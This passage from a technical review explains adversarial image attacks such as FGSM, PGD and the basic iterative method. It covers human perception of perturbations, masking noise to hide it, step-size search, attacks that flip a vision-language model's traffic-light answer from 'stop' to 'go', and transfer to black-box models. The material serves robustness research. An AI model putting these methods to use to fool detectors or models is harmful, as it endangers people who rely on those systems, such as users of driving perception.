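People found tampering much easier to spot in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), where eight participants judged single images as "original" or "modified". They called 80.8% of the images altered by GI-FGSM modified, compared with only 8.5% of the clean images. Despite its name, GI-FGSM is a multi-step attack. DiffAttack was the hardest to spot, at 43.0%, but it was also less successful at fooling other models. The researchers treat these results as only a rough indication because the test was so small.

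### Naming the object

Goodfellow has defended the max norm as a way to keep an image's class the same, which is a different aim from hiding the change. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance. A sign perturbation of 0.25 can have a Euclidean length of up to 7.0, so a Euclidean limit loose enough to allow it would also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9. Under the max norm, the two digits are 0.996 apart, almost the greatest distance possible, so a limit of 0.25 rules out that change.

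The max norm gives less protection for photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 99 people to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes. Each person saw either clean pictures or pictures altered by one of two attacks. Both attacks took many steps and had a limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. After each step, one attack adjusted the picture to raise its structural similarity to the original, and the other adjusted it to lower that similarity.

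| Pictures | Average accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4.45 |
| Attacked, with similarity raised | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attacked, with similarity lowered | 36% | 3.04 |

People thus mostly recognised some pictures within the same limit but not others. But 25 grey levels is three times the customary limit for CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues took the figure of 0.1 from the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, where it applied to preprocessed images and probably amounted to about half as many grey levels. They acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

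Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how well people classify images perturbed within the customary limit of 8 grey levels. They used AutoAttack, a set of multi-step attacks, against a network that still classified 73.71% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%.

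That figure means that the three labellers got about 64% of the difficult images right. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also misnamed between 11% and 15% of the clean ones. Roughly a third of the estimated 9.5% error may therefore come from pictures that were hard to recognise even without the attack.

Some of the attacked pictures had clearly changed, though. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 as invalid, meaning that people and the AI model GPT-4, used as a fourth labeller, mostly failed to identify the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect at 8 grey levels on CIFAR-100, based on the researchers' own inspection rather than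 a test with participants.

These results weaken the usual assumption that a change of 8 grey levels always leaves the label intact. The distances between CIFAR-10 classes show only that such a change can't turn one picture in the collection into another with a different label, not what people will see in the changed picture. The evidence is limited because it comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study and from tiny pictures. The network used to compute the perturbation also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perturbations computed on attack-resistant networks fooled people more easily, and both they and Sharif and colleagues used such a network. The speckle that FGSM produces on an ordinary network is less likely to resemble another object.

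### Small effects on human judgement

A perturbation can influence people even when it doesn't change what they would normally call the object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 38 people saw photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the perturbations in many steps against ten networks at once, with a limit of 32 grey levels. The perturbations were visible, but people with unlimited time could generally still name the animal or vegetable.

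Participants made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean ones. To check whether the perturbation simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also showed the pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, which kept its strength and texture but removed nearly all its effect on the networks. Participants were still less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up. In another test, where neither of the answers offered was correct, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

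Later results suggest time pressure was not the whole explanation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the inverted noise. At 32 grey levels, however, the noise may simply have covered details people needed to tell the animals apart.

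The researchers therefore tested smaller perturbations, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. A multi-step attack had pushed one version towards one wrong class and the other towards a different wrong class. Participants might be asked, for example, which of two altered pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The researchers also asked about the other wrong class, so that participants could not score well by always choosing the clearer or noisier picture.

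At 2 grey levels, people chose the version that the attack favoured in 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations chose that version in 85.3% of trials. When people named single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels. Perturbations within the usual limits can therefore slightly bias a forced choice without changing what people ordinarily see.

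None of these naming and choice experiments used single-step noise. FGSM noise is usually larger overall than multi-step noise with the same limit, but less precisely tuned to fool the classifier, so we can't tell from these results alone whether it would affect people more or less.

### Making single-step noise less visible

An attacker can hide FGSM noise better by weakening it where people would notice it. One method multiplies the sign step by a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel value:

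x + ε · m · sign(g)

A value near 0 protects a smooth area, and a value near 1 keeps the noise in a textured one. The predicted gain in loss is

ε · (m₁|g₁| + m₂|g₂| + … + mₙ|gₙ|)

The predicted gain can't exceed that of plain FGSM, for which every m is 1. The reduction depends on where the gradient is large. If the textured half of a picture accounts for 80% of the gradient's total absolute value, attacking only that half reduces the predicted gain by just a fifth.

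Hassan, Younis and colleagues, in *Integrating Single-Shot Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) with Classical Image Processing Techniques*, used masks to keep noise out of the more uniform parts of ImageNet photographs. They divided each picture into blocks of 5 × 5 pixels and scored each block by the variance of its values or by their entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The mask removed the noise from blocks that scored below a threshold. Some versions also set a separate limit on the size of the noise for each colour, with the largest for red and the smallest for green, which contributes most to perceived brightness.

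Plain FGSM changed the Inception v3 classifier's label for 78.12% of the images. Variance-based masks reduced this to 72.51–74.84%, and entropy-based masks to 70.61–72.78%. These figures come from low thresholds, which leave most of the noise in place. With the entropy mask and separate colour limits, the average SSIM (1 means two images are identical) rose from 0.62 to 0.71. The attack's success rate therefore fell by about 7.5 percentage points in exchange for a modest improvement in similarity.

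A higher threshold raised the average SSIM to 0.88, but the success rates above do not apply at that threshold. Much of the improvement came from adding less noise, since the mean squared change fell from 0.018 to 0.006. Hassan and colleagues did not test the pictures on people. They measured the improvement with SSIM, which Sen and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to what viewers notice.

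Scaling the noise by the size of the gradient, instead of using only the gradient's sign, also makes the noise weaker in most places, but it can lose much of the predicted gain. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with one dominant gradient entry, the scaled step has only about a tenth of the sign step's predicted gain. When the gradient is spread more evenly, the scaled step loses less of the gain, but the noise also shrinks less.

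## How does success depend on the size of the step and the number of steps?

Raising the size limit ε gives an attacker more perturbations to choose from, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker. But FGSM always takes a step of the full permitted length, and on some images a long step is less effective than a short one. Multi-step attacks avoid much of this problem by recomputing the gradient after each step.

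### A plateau on ImageNet and a steady fall on MNIST

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, with perturbation limits from 2 to 128 grey levels. At 2 grey levels the attack roughly halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is right. Accuracy stayed at about that level up to 32 grey levels, then declined slowly, almost to zero at 128. At that size the noise makes the images unrecognisable to people too, so the final decline is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to the classifier.

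In their other 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues give figures for the flat part of the curve. A copy of Inception v3 that classified 76.8% of clean images correctly scored 40.7% with a step of 2 grey levels, 39.0% at 4, 37.9% at 8 and 36.7% at 16. Making the step eight times as large lowered accuracy by only 4 more percentage points.

The small digit classifier in Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial behaves quite differently.

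| Limit (0 to 1 scale) | Grey levels | Accuracy on MNIST | Fall from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.73% | |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 96.30% | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 90.59% | 5.7 |
| 0.15 | 38.3 | 77.93% | 12.7 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 55.79% | 22.1 |
| 0.25 | 63.8 | 32.54% | 23.3 |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 16.54% | 16.0 |

The digit network's accuracy shows no plateau. It falls slowly at first and fastest in the middle, and at the largest step size it is still above the 10% expected from guessing. The tutorial's remark that accuracy reaches the level of guessing between 0.25 and 0.3 doesn't fit its own figures. Accuracy also falls over very different ranges of step size in the two networks. A step of 12.8 grey levels is in the middle of Inception v3's plateau, but it lowers the digit network's accuracy by only 2.4 points.

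In a linear classifier, the gradient's direction stays useful as the step grows. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, ran FGSM on a logistic regression model for the ten MNIST digits. Accuracy fell from 92.68% on clean images to 85.56% at a limit of 0.01, 16.62% at 0.05, 0.44% at 0.1 and zero at 0.5. In a linear model, the gap between two class scores changes at a constant rate with step size, so a wrong class that overtakes the true one stays ahead at larger steps unless clipping interferes.

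### Why a longer step can do worse

In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so the loss follows a curve. Suppose that a sign step of size t, on the 0 to 1 scale, changes the loss by

0.8t − 10t²

The first term is the gain that the input gradient predicts, the same 0.8 per unit of step as in the earlier three-pixel example. The second term represents curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out.

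| Step size t | Grey levels | Predicted gain | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 0.06 | 15 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 0.080 | −0.020 |

The loss peaks at t = 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, and returns to its starting value at 0.08. Larger steps make the classifier more confident in the right answer than it was before the attack. The numbers are tiny because the example has only three pixels, but the shape of the curve is what matters. For any curve of the form st − ct², the best step size is s/(2c), and the gain there is s²/(4c), half of what the linear approximation predicts. Doubling the curvature halves both the best step size and the gain.

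The plateau may arise because every image has its own curve. When the limit rises from 8 to 16 grey levels, the longer step pushes some images into a wrong class for the first time and carries others past their peak and back into the true class. If the two groups are about the same size, accuracy hardly changes, although the attack now fools the model on a different set of images.

Some images do recover in this way. The single step towards the least likely class left Inception v3 2.3 percentage points more accurate at 16 grey levels than at 8, so at least 1,150 of the 50,000 images must have returned to the right label. FGSM's own curve never rises between 2 and 16 grey levels, so it is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Kurakin and colleagues point out that FGSM adds noise in proportion to ε, which explains the fall at the end of the curve better than the flat stretch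 before it.

The loss doesn't have to turn downwards for a longer step to be wasted. If the gradient a few grey levels away has little in common with the gradient at the original image, the rest of the step is not much better than random noise. (Models trained on single-step attacks can produce rising curves for a separate reason.)

### The smallest step that works for one image

Since the direction of the FGSM step doesn't depend on its size, an attacker can compute the gradient once and try many sizes. To find the smallest one that works, the attacker multiplies the sign pattern by 1 grey level, adds it to the image and runs the classifier, then tries 2 grey levels, and so on until the label changes. Searching sizes up to 16 takes one gradient computation and at most 16 further forward passes. If fractions of a grey level matter, the attacker can then repeatedly halve the interval between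 the last failure and the first success.

A binary search over the whole range from the start would be faster, but it can miss a successful attack because an image misclassified at one perturbation size may be classified correctly at a larger one. For example, if the label is wrong only between 3 and 6 grey levels, a search that starts at 8 gets the correct label, tries only larger sizes after that, and reports that the attack fails.

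The difference between this search and an error rate at a fixed limit is easiest to see with five invented images.

| Image | Sizes that give a wrong label, in grey levels | Smallest successful size | FGSM at 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and above | 1 | Succeeds |
| B | 3 to 6 | 3 | Fails |
| C | 6 and above | 6 | Succeeds |
| D | 12 and above | 12 | Fails |
| E | None up to 16 | None found | Fails |

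The classifier's error rate is 40% under FGSM with a step of 8 grey levels. The search finds a successful step of 8 grey levels or less for three of the five images, so the error rate within the same limit is at least 60%. The additional image is B, for which a smaller step succeeds but the full step goes too far and fails.

The search also produces a list of smallest successful sizes, which gives the error rate at every limit rather than just one, along with summaries such as the median (6 grey levels here). On the MNIST curve, accuracy falls by about 45 percentage points between sizes of 0.15 and 0.25. If few digits are classified correctly again at larger sizes, then about 45% of all digits have a smallest successful size in that range.

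For any single image, the search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, because it tests perturbations along only one line, and a smaller perturbation in another direction may succeed.

### The basic iterative method

The obvious remedy for a gradient that changes is to compute it again. Kurakin and colleagues did this in the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α:

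x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the image after k steps. The clip function moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value.

With a limit of 8 grey levels and a step size of 1, a pixel that starts at 120 rises to 128 in eight steps if its gradient entry stays positive. A ninth step would raise it to 129, but clipping returns it to 128. If the entry then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 127. The final value can therefore be any whole number from 112 to 128, whereas FGSM would change it to 112 or 128, or leave it at 120 if the gradient entry were zero.

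Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps when the limit ε is 8 and 20 when it is 16. They chose this rule heuristically, to let pixel values reach the edge of the permitted range without the experiments needing too much computation.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard multi-step attack, usually adds a random starting point. The name comes from optimisation. The attack descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss, and "projection" means returning to the nearest permitted image. Under the max norm, that is just clipping. The attack works as follows:

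1. The program adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. It computes the input gradient at the current image.
3. It moves every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.
4. It clips every value to within ε of the original, and then to the valid range.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. It runs the classifier on the result. If the label is still right, it can begin again from another random point.

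Without the random start, the attack follows the same path every time, so repeating it gives the same result. A new starting point may lead it to a higher peak in the loss. A random start also helps when the gradient at the original image is zero or misleading.

Each step requires one gradient computation, so an attack with 10 steps takes about ten times as long as FGSM, and one with 10 steps and five starting points takes about fifty times as long. The extra time matters most in training, where the attack runs on every image in every round. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack requires nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

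The step size and the number of steps have to suit the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues train with 10 steps of 2 grey levels and a limit of 8. A pixel value can move 20 grey levels in total, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) lists a PGD attack with a limit of 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, but only 5 steps of 2. No pixel value can move more than 10 grey levels from its random starting point, so most of the permitted range is out of reach. The same study runs FGSM at 8 grey levels, so comparing the two results would not show what the extra steps achieve.

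Steps can also be too large. If α equals ε and the attack starts from the original image, the first step moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range. In the next step, each value can only stay there or move back by a full step, so the attack loses much of the benefit of recomputing the gradient.

### What a single step misses

Pixels interact in a neural network, so the best change to one pixel can depend on what has happened to another. Suppose an image has two pixel values, a and b are the changes to them, and the limit is 1 in some convenient unit. Let the loss change by

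2a + b − 3ab

At the original image the gradient is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both values by 1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 3, but the last term cancels this increase, so the loss doesn't change. The next table shows a multi-step attack that starts from the original image and takes steps of 0.25.

| Steps taken | a | b | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
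| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.50 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| FGSM, one full step | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the first two steps, the attack raises both values, as FGSM does. By then a is large enough that raising b further would lower the loss, so the second gradient entry is negative and the attack starts lowering b. After eight steps it reaches a gain of 4, the highest possible within the limit. If the loss had no interaction term, the extra steps would achieve nothing, because both attacks would reach the same point.

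A real model can show a similar pattern. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a 20-step PGD attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about images. Before the attack, the model was shown a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, and it correctly answered "stop". After four steps, the raw score for "stop" was still 1.3 above the score for "go". After eight, "go" led by 4.2, which made it about 66 times as likely as "stop". By step 20, the lead was 8.1. The attack gained 5.5 points between steps 4 and 8 but only 0.3 between steps 16 and 20, so a much longer run would probably have added little.

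Multi-step attacks are not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either. They move toward a nearby local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest within the perturbation limit. Failure after more steps and from more starting points is stronger evidence that the model is robust, but it is not proof.

### One step and many steps at the same limit

Against undefended classifiers, single-step and multi-step attacks with the same perturbation limit often have very different success rates. The 2016 experiments on Inception v3 varied both the number of steps and the goal of the attack.

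| Limit, in grey levels | FGSM | Basic iterative method | One step towards the least likely class | Many steps towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 29.5% | 0.7% |

(The figures are top-1 accuracies. They come from separately trained copies of the network, with clean accuracies between 76.8% and 78.4%.)

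The goal of the attack matters as much as the number of steps. For perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, a single step towards the least likely class did about as well as the basic iterative method, which used ten steps at the 8-level limit. Only taking many steps towards a chosen wrong class fooled the network on nearly every image. With that attack, accuracy also kept falling as the limit grew, instead of levelling off.

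Extra steps also make the errors more serious. In a test on 1,000 images at 16 grey levels, FGSM caused the network's first choice to be wrong for 65% of images, and the true class was missing from its top five for 46%. For the basic iterative method the figures were 78% and 76%, so in nearly every error the true class had dropped out of the top five. (Perturbations from the multi-step attacks carry over to other models less often, however.)

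With perturbations below 48 grey levels, the basic iterative method did better than FGSM on Inception v3. Above that size it stopped improving, and FGSM overtook it by adding so much noise that it obscured the picture. The iterative method changes pixel values only as far as the gradient indicates, so it doesn't obscure the picture in the same way.

In more recent tests on ordinary networks, multi-step attacks also reduced accuracy more than FGSM. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 94.98% on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 0.06, or about 15 grey levels, its accuracy fell to 18.72% under FGSM and zero under PGD. Their reported distortion implies that PGD typically changed each pixel value by about 9 grey levels, compared with the full 15 for FGSM, so PGD did more damage with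 a smaller perturbation. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that, at a limit of 25.5 grey levels, FGSM reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.48% to 17.09%, while PGD with 10 steps reduced it to 2.00%.

The pattern extends to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked the widely used detector YOLOv8 on camera images from a small robot car. They measured precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that are detected. The perturbation limit was 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, although they equate it with 8 grey levels.

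| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The detector kept about two thirds of its original recall under FGSM and less than a quarter under PGD. Anyone testing it with FGSM alone would have greatly overestimated how many vehicles and traffic lights it would still find under attack.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

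Most of the classifiers discussed so far are convolutional networks. Vision transformers (ViTs) instead cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. They are often more accurate on unperturbed images, but this doesn't protect them from a single gradient step. Korotkova and Katrutsa ran FGSM on a ViT and on ResNet-56, an older convolutional network, using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

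| Limit, in grey levels | ViT | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 97.28% | 94.37% |
| 8 | 22.58% | 50.72% |
| 16 | 15.98% | 41.54% |
| 32 | 13.24% | 32.60% |
| 64 | 12.67% | 20.90% |

The ViT was more accurate than ResNet-56 on clean images but much less accurate under attack. Its larger input may be part of the reason. FGSM changed 150,528 values per image for the ViT, which matches a picture enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, but only about 3,072 for ResNet-56. The networks also differ in design, size and training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of input size. The ViT's curve is nearly flat above 16 grey levels because its accuracy was already close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, whereas Inception v3's curve flattens for a different reason.

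CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. It can classify photographs without further training by choosing the class name that fits best, and many vision-language models use its image encoder. According to *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), PGD reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 1.1%.

### Open vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which generates a text answer. An attacker with access to the weights can compute the input gradient through both parts. The loss measures how likely the model is to produce the right answer, or one the attacker wants.

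*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model built on a CLIP encoder. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 75.46% to 26.34% at a perturbation limit of 8 grey levels. On VizWiz, a similar set, it fell from 43.55% to 9.83% at 4 grey levels and 8.94% at 8, so most of the drop came at the smaller limit.

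On a captioning task, replacing the model's original encoder with Sim-CLIP, an encoder trained to resist attacks, made captions somewhat worse for ordinary pictures but much better under attack. Without an attack, the score fell from 121.30 to 106.80. Under attack, it rose from 12.86 to 60.68 at 4 grey levels and from 6.34 to 38.06 at 8.

A similar experiment gave far milder results. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD, using 500 questions from VQAv2.

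| Limit, in grey levels | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

These curves probably reflect the attack more than the models. A limit of 255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered more than half of the questions correctly. Some questions can be guessed without seeing the picture, and an answer counted as correct if it merely contained the expected one. But Llama's accuracy was higher at 128 grey levels than at 8. Sampling error of 3 or 4 points may explain some of this, and an attack that failed to use its larger limit would explain the rest.

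Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at the larger perturbation limits. The comparison is weak because Llama started at only 42.8% accuracy, and a model that already gets most questions wrong has less accuracy to lose. Meta reports 75.2% for the full collection, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own setup, such as the format of the prompts.

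Other open models differ widely in how they respond to larger perturbations. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used targeted attacks, with each target taken from a second, randomly chosen image. Success rates exceeded 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation limits. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small perturbations but became increasingly vulnerable as the limit grew. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the success rate stayed at around 2% at every limit. The paper treats Phi as highly robust, but as with Llama, the low success rate may be due to the attack, and only trying a different attack on the same model could determine this.

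### The most robust published classifiers

Classifiers trained against multi-step attacks keep much more of their accuracy. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest ImageNet models on 1,000 images at a limit of 4 grey levels in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. All four had been trained with three-step PGD at the same limit. The table also includes the CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, tested at 8 grey levels.

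| Model | Images | Limit, in grey levels | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 4 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 4 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | Not reported | 73.71% |

Swin-L and ViT-B/16 are both transformers, so transformers can be among the most robust or the most fragile networks, depending on how researchers train them. Even the best of the ImageNet models misclassifies 17 more images per hundred under AutoAttack than without an attack.

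AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points more than 100 steps of PGD did. It combines four attacks, including versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Evans and colleagues put its running time at five to ten times that of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was about 1 point higher under 40 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. For robust classifiers, a long PGD attack therefore gives accuracy close to AutoAttack's in much less time.

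Progress on the CIFAR-10 benchmark has slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models from RobustBench's ranking at 8 grey levels, and all of them date from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place.

High robust accuracy at a small limit also doesn't mean that a network classifies pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the four ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the pictures designed to set a given model against another, the model's choice matched an individual participant's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

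## Does the perturbation still work on other models and through a camera?

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can compute a perturbation on another model, called the source model, and submit the altered image to the target. If the target also misclassifies the image, the perturbation has transferred. Printing and photographing an altered image can stop the attack from working, because the printer and camera change every pixel value before the classifier receives the image. FGSM perturbations withstand both the change of model and the printing and photographing better than those from some attacks that fool the source model far more often.

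### Why a perturbation would transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with the same arithmetic as the attack itself. A step that raises the target's loss doesn't have to be the best step for that model. If g is the source model's input gradient and h is the target's, the predicted gain on the target is

ε · (sign(g) · h)

This is positive whenever the sign step points even slightly in the direction of the target's gradient. Suppose the two gradients have the same sign for 55% of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph, and the entries of h are all the same size. The 45% of signs that are wrong cancel most of the benefit, leaving 10% of the gain predicted for a white-box attack. Random signs would typically achieve only 1/388 of that gain, so the transferred step is about 39 times as effective as noise of the same size.

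The models' gradients might agree because the models learned from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, which learns about the same weights from different subsets of the data. If so, different models should make the same mistakes. To test this, they computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network for MNIST and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the RBF and maxout networks was 54.3%. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, but that baseline is too low because any reasonable classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

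Of all the images that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network for 54.6%, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. These figures and the agreement rates imply that about 65% of the images also fooled the softmax classifier, but only about 29% fooled the much less linear RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

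Later experiments controlled how similar the models were. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained eight pairs of small MNIST networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate of a multi-step attack was about 92% within the parallel pairs and 17% within the perpendicular pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks that store overlapping features. Transfer was 98% when correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features alike, 33% when the features were correlated only in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

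Evidence from photograph classifiers is harder to interpret. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the gradients of several ImageNet models and found them almost perpendicular, with cosines close to 0. This does not rule out a shared direction, because the cosine between two random directions in 150,528 dimensions is typically only about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look like zero in a table of results, but a step along one model's gradient would still be about 19 times as effective against the other model as a random step.

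The two models' gradients also don't need to match if many directions lead to errors on both. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found many mutually perpendicular perturbations for the same image that together span one connected region of misclassified points. It also found that the class boundaries of quite different types of models lie close together.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer also depended strongly on what the source and target models had in common. The most important factor for one attack was whether the models shared an underlying network design, while for another it was whether they shared pretraining and training data.

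### Tests between Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 16 grey levels. They used two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting points, a third version with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 images and kept those that the model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that another model also misclassified.

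When the first Inception v3 was the source, the transfer rate to the other three networks was 47% to 58% for FGSM and 33% to 46% for the basic iterative method. The iterative least-likely-class method, which takes many steps towards the class with the lowest probability, fooled the source most often, but its transfer rate was 9% to 13%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks overfit, meaning they exploit details of one network's weights that other networks don't share.

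They also reported the target's error rate on all 1,000 altered images, without the filter. On that measure, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method almost disappears.

| Measure | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the source model | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Transfer rate to the second Inception v3 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Error rate on the second Inception v3, all images | 52% | 51% | 32% |
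| Transfer rate to Inception v4 | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| Error rate on Inception v4, all images | 45% | 42% | 27% |

The measures differ because the attacks create different numbers of new errors on the source model. Inception v3 gets about 22 in 100 images wrong without any attack, so FGSM creates about 43 new errors per 100 images on the source, and 56% of those, or 24, carry over to the second copy. The basic iterative method creates more new errors, about 56, but a smaller share of them carries over (46%, or 26), so the two totals are close. For the least-likely-class method, only about 10 of 78 new errors carry over, so most of its 32% error rate on the second copy comes from images that the network gets wrong without an attack.

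The transfer rate is the right measure for an attacker who can choose which image to send and first checks that it fools the source model. The error rate is better suited to an attacker who has to alter whatever images they are given. FGSM still has a clear lead on the top-five error rate, which counts an error only if the true class is missing from the target's top five predictions. Its top-five error rate on the other three networks was 22% to 28%, compared with 13% to 18% for the basic iterative method.

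For every attack, adversarial images transferred more often when the size limit was larger. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the limit from 8 to 16 grey levels, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second Inception v3 grew by more than 20%. A larger perturbation therefore helps a black-box attacker more than one would expect from FGSM's flat accuracy curve on the source model.

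### Momentum and varied inputs

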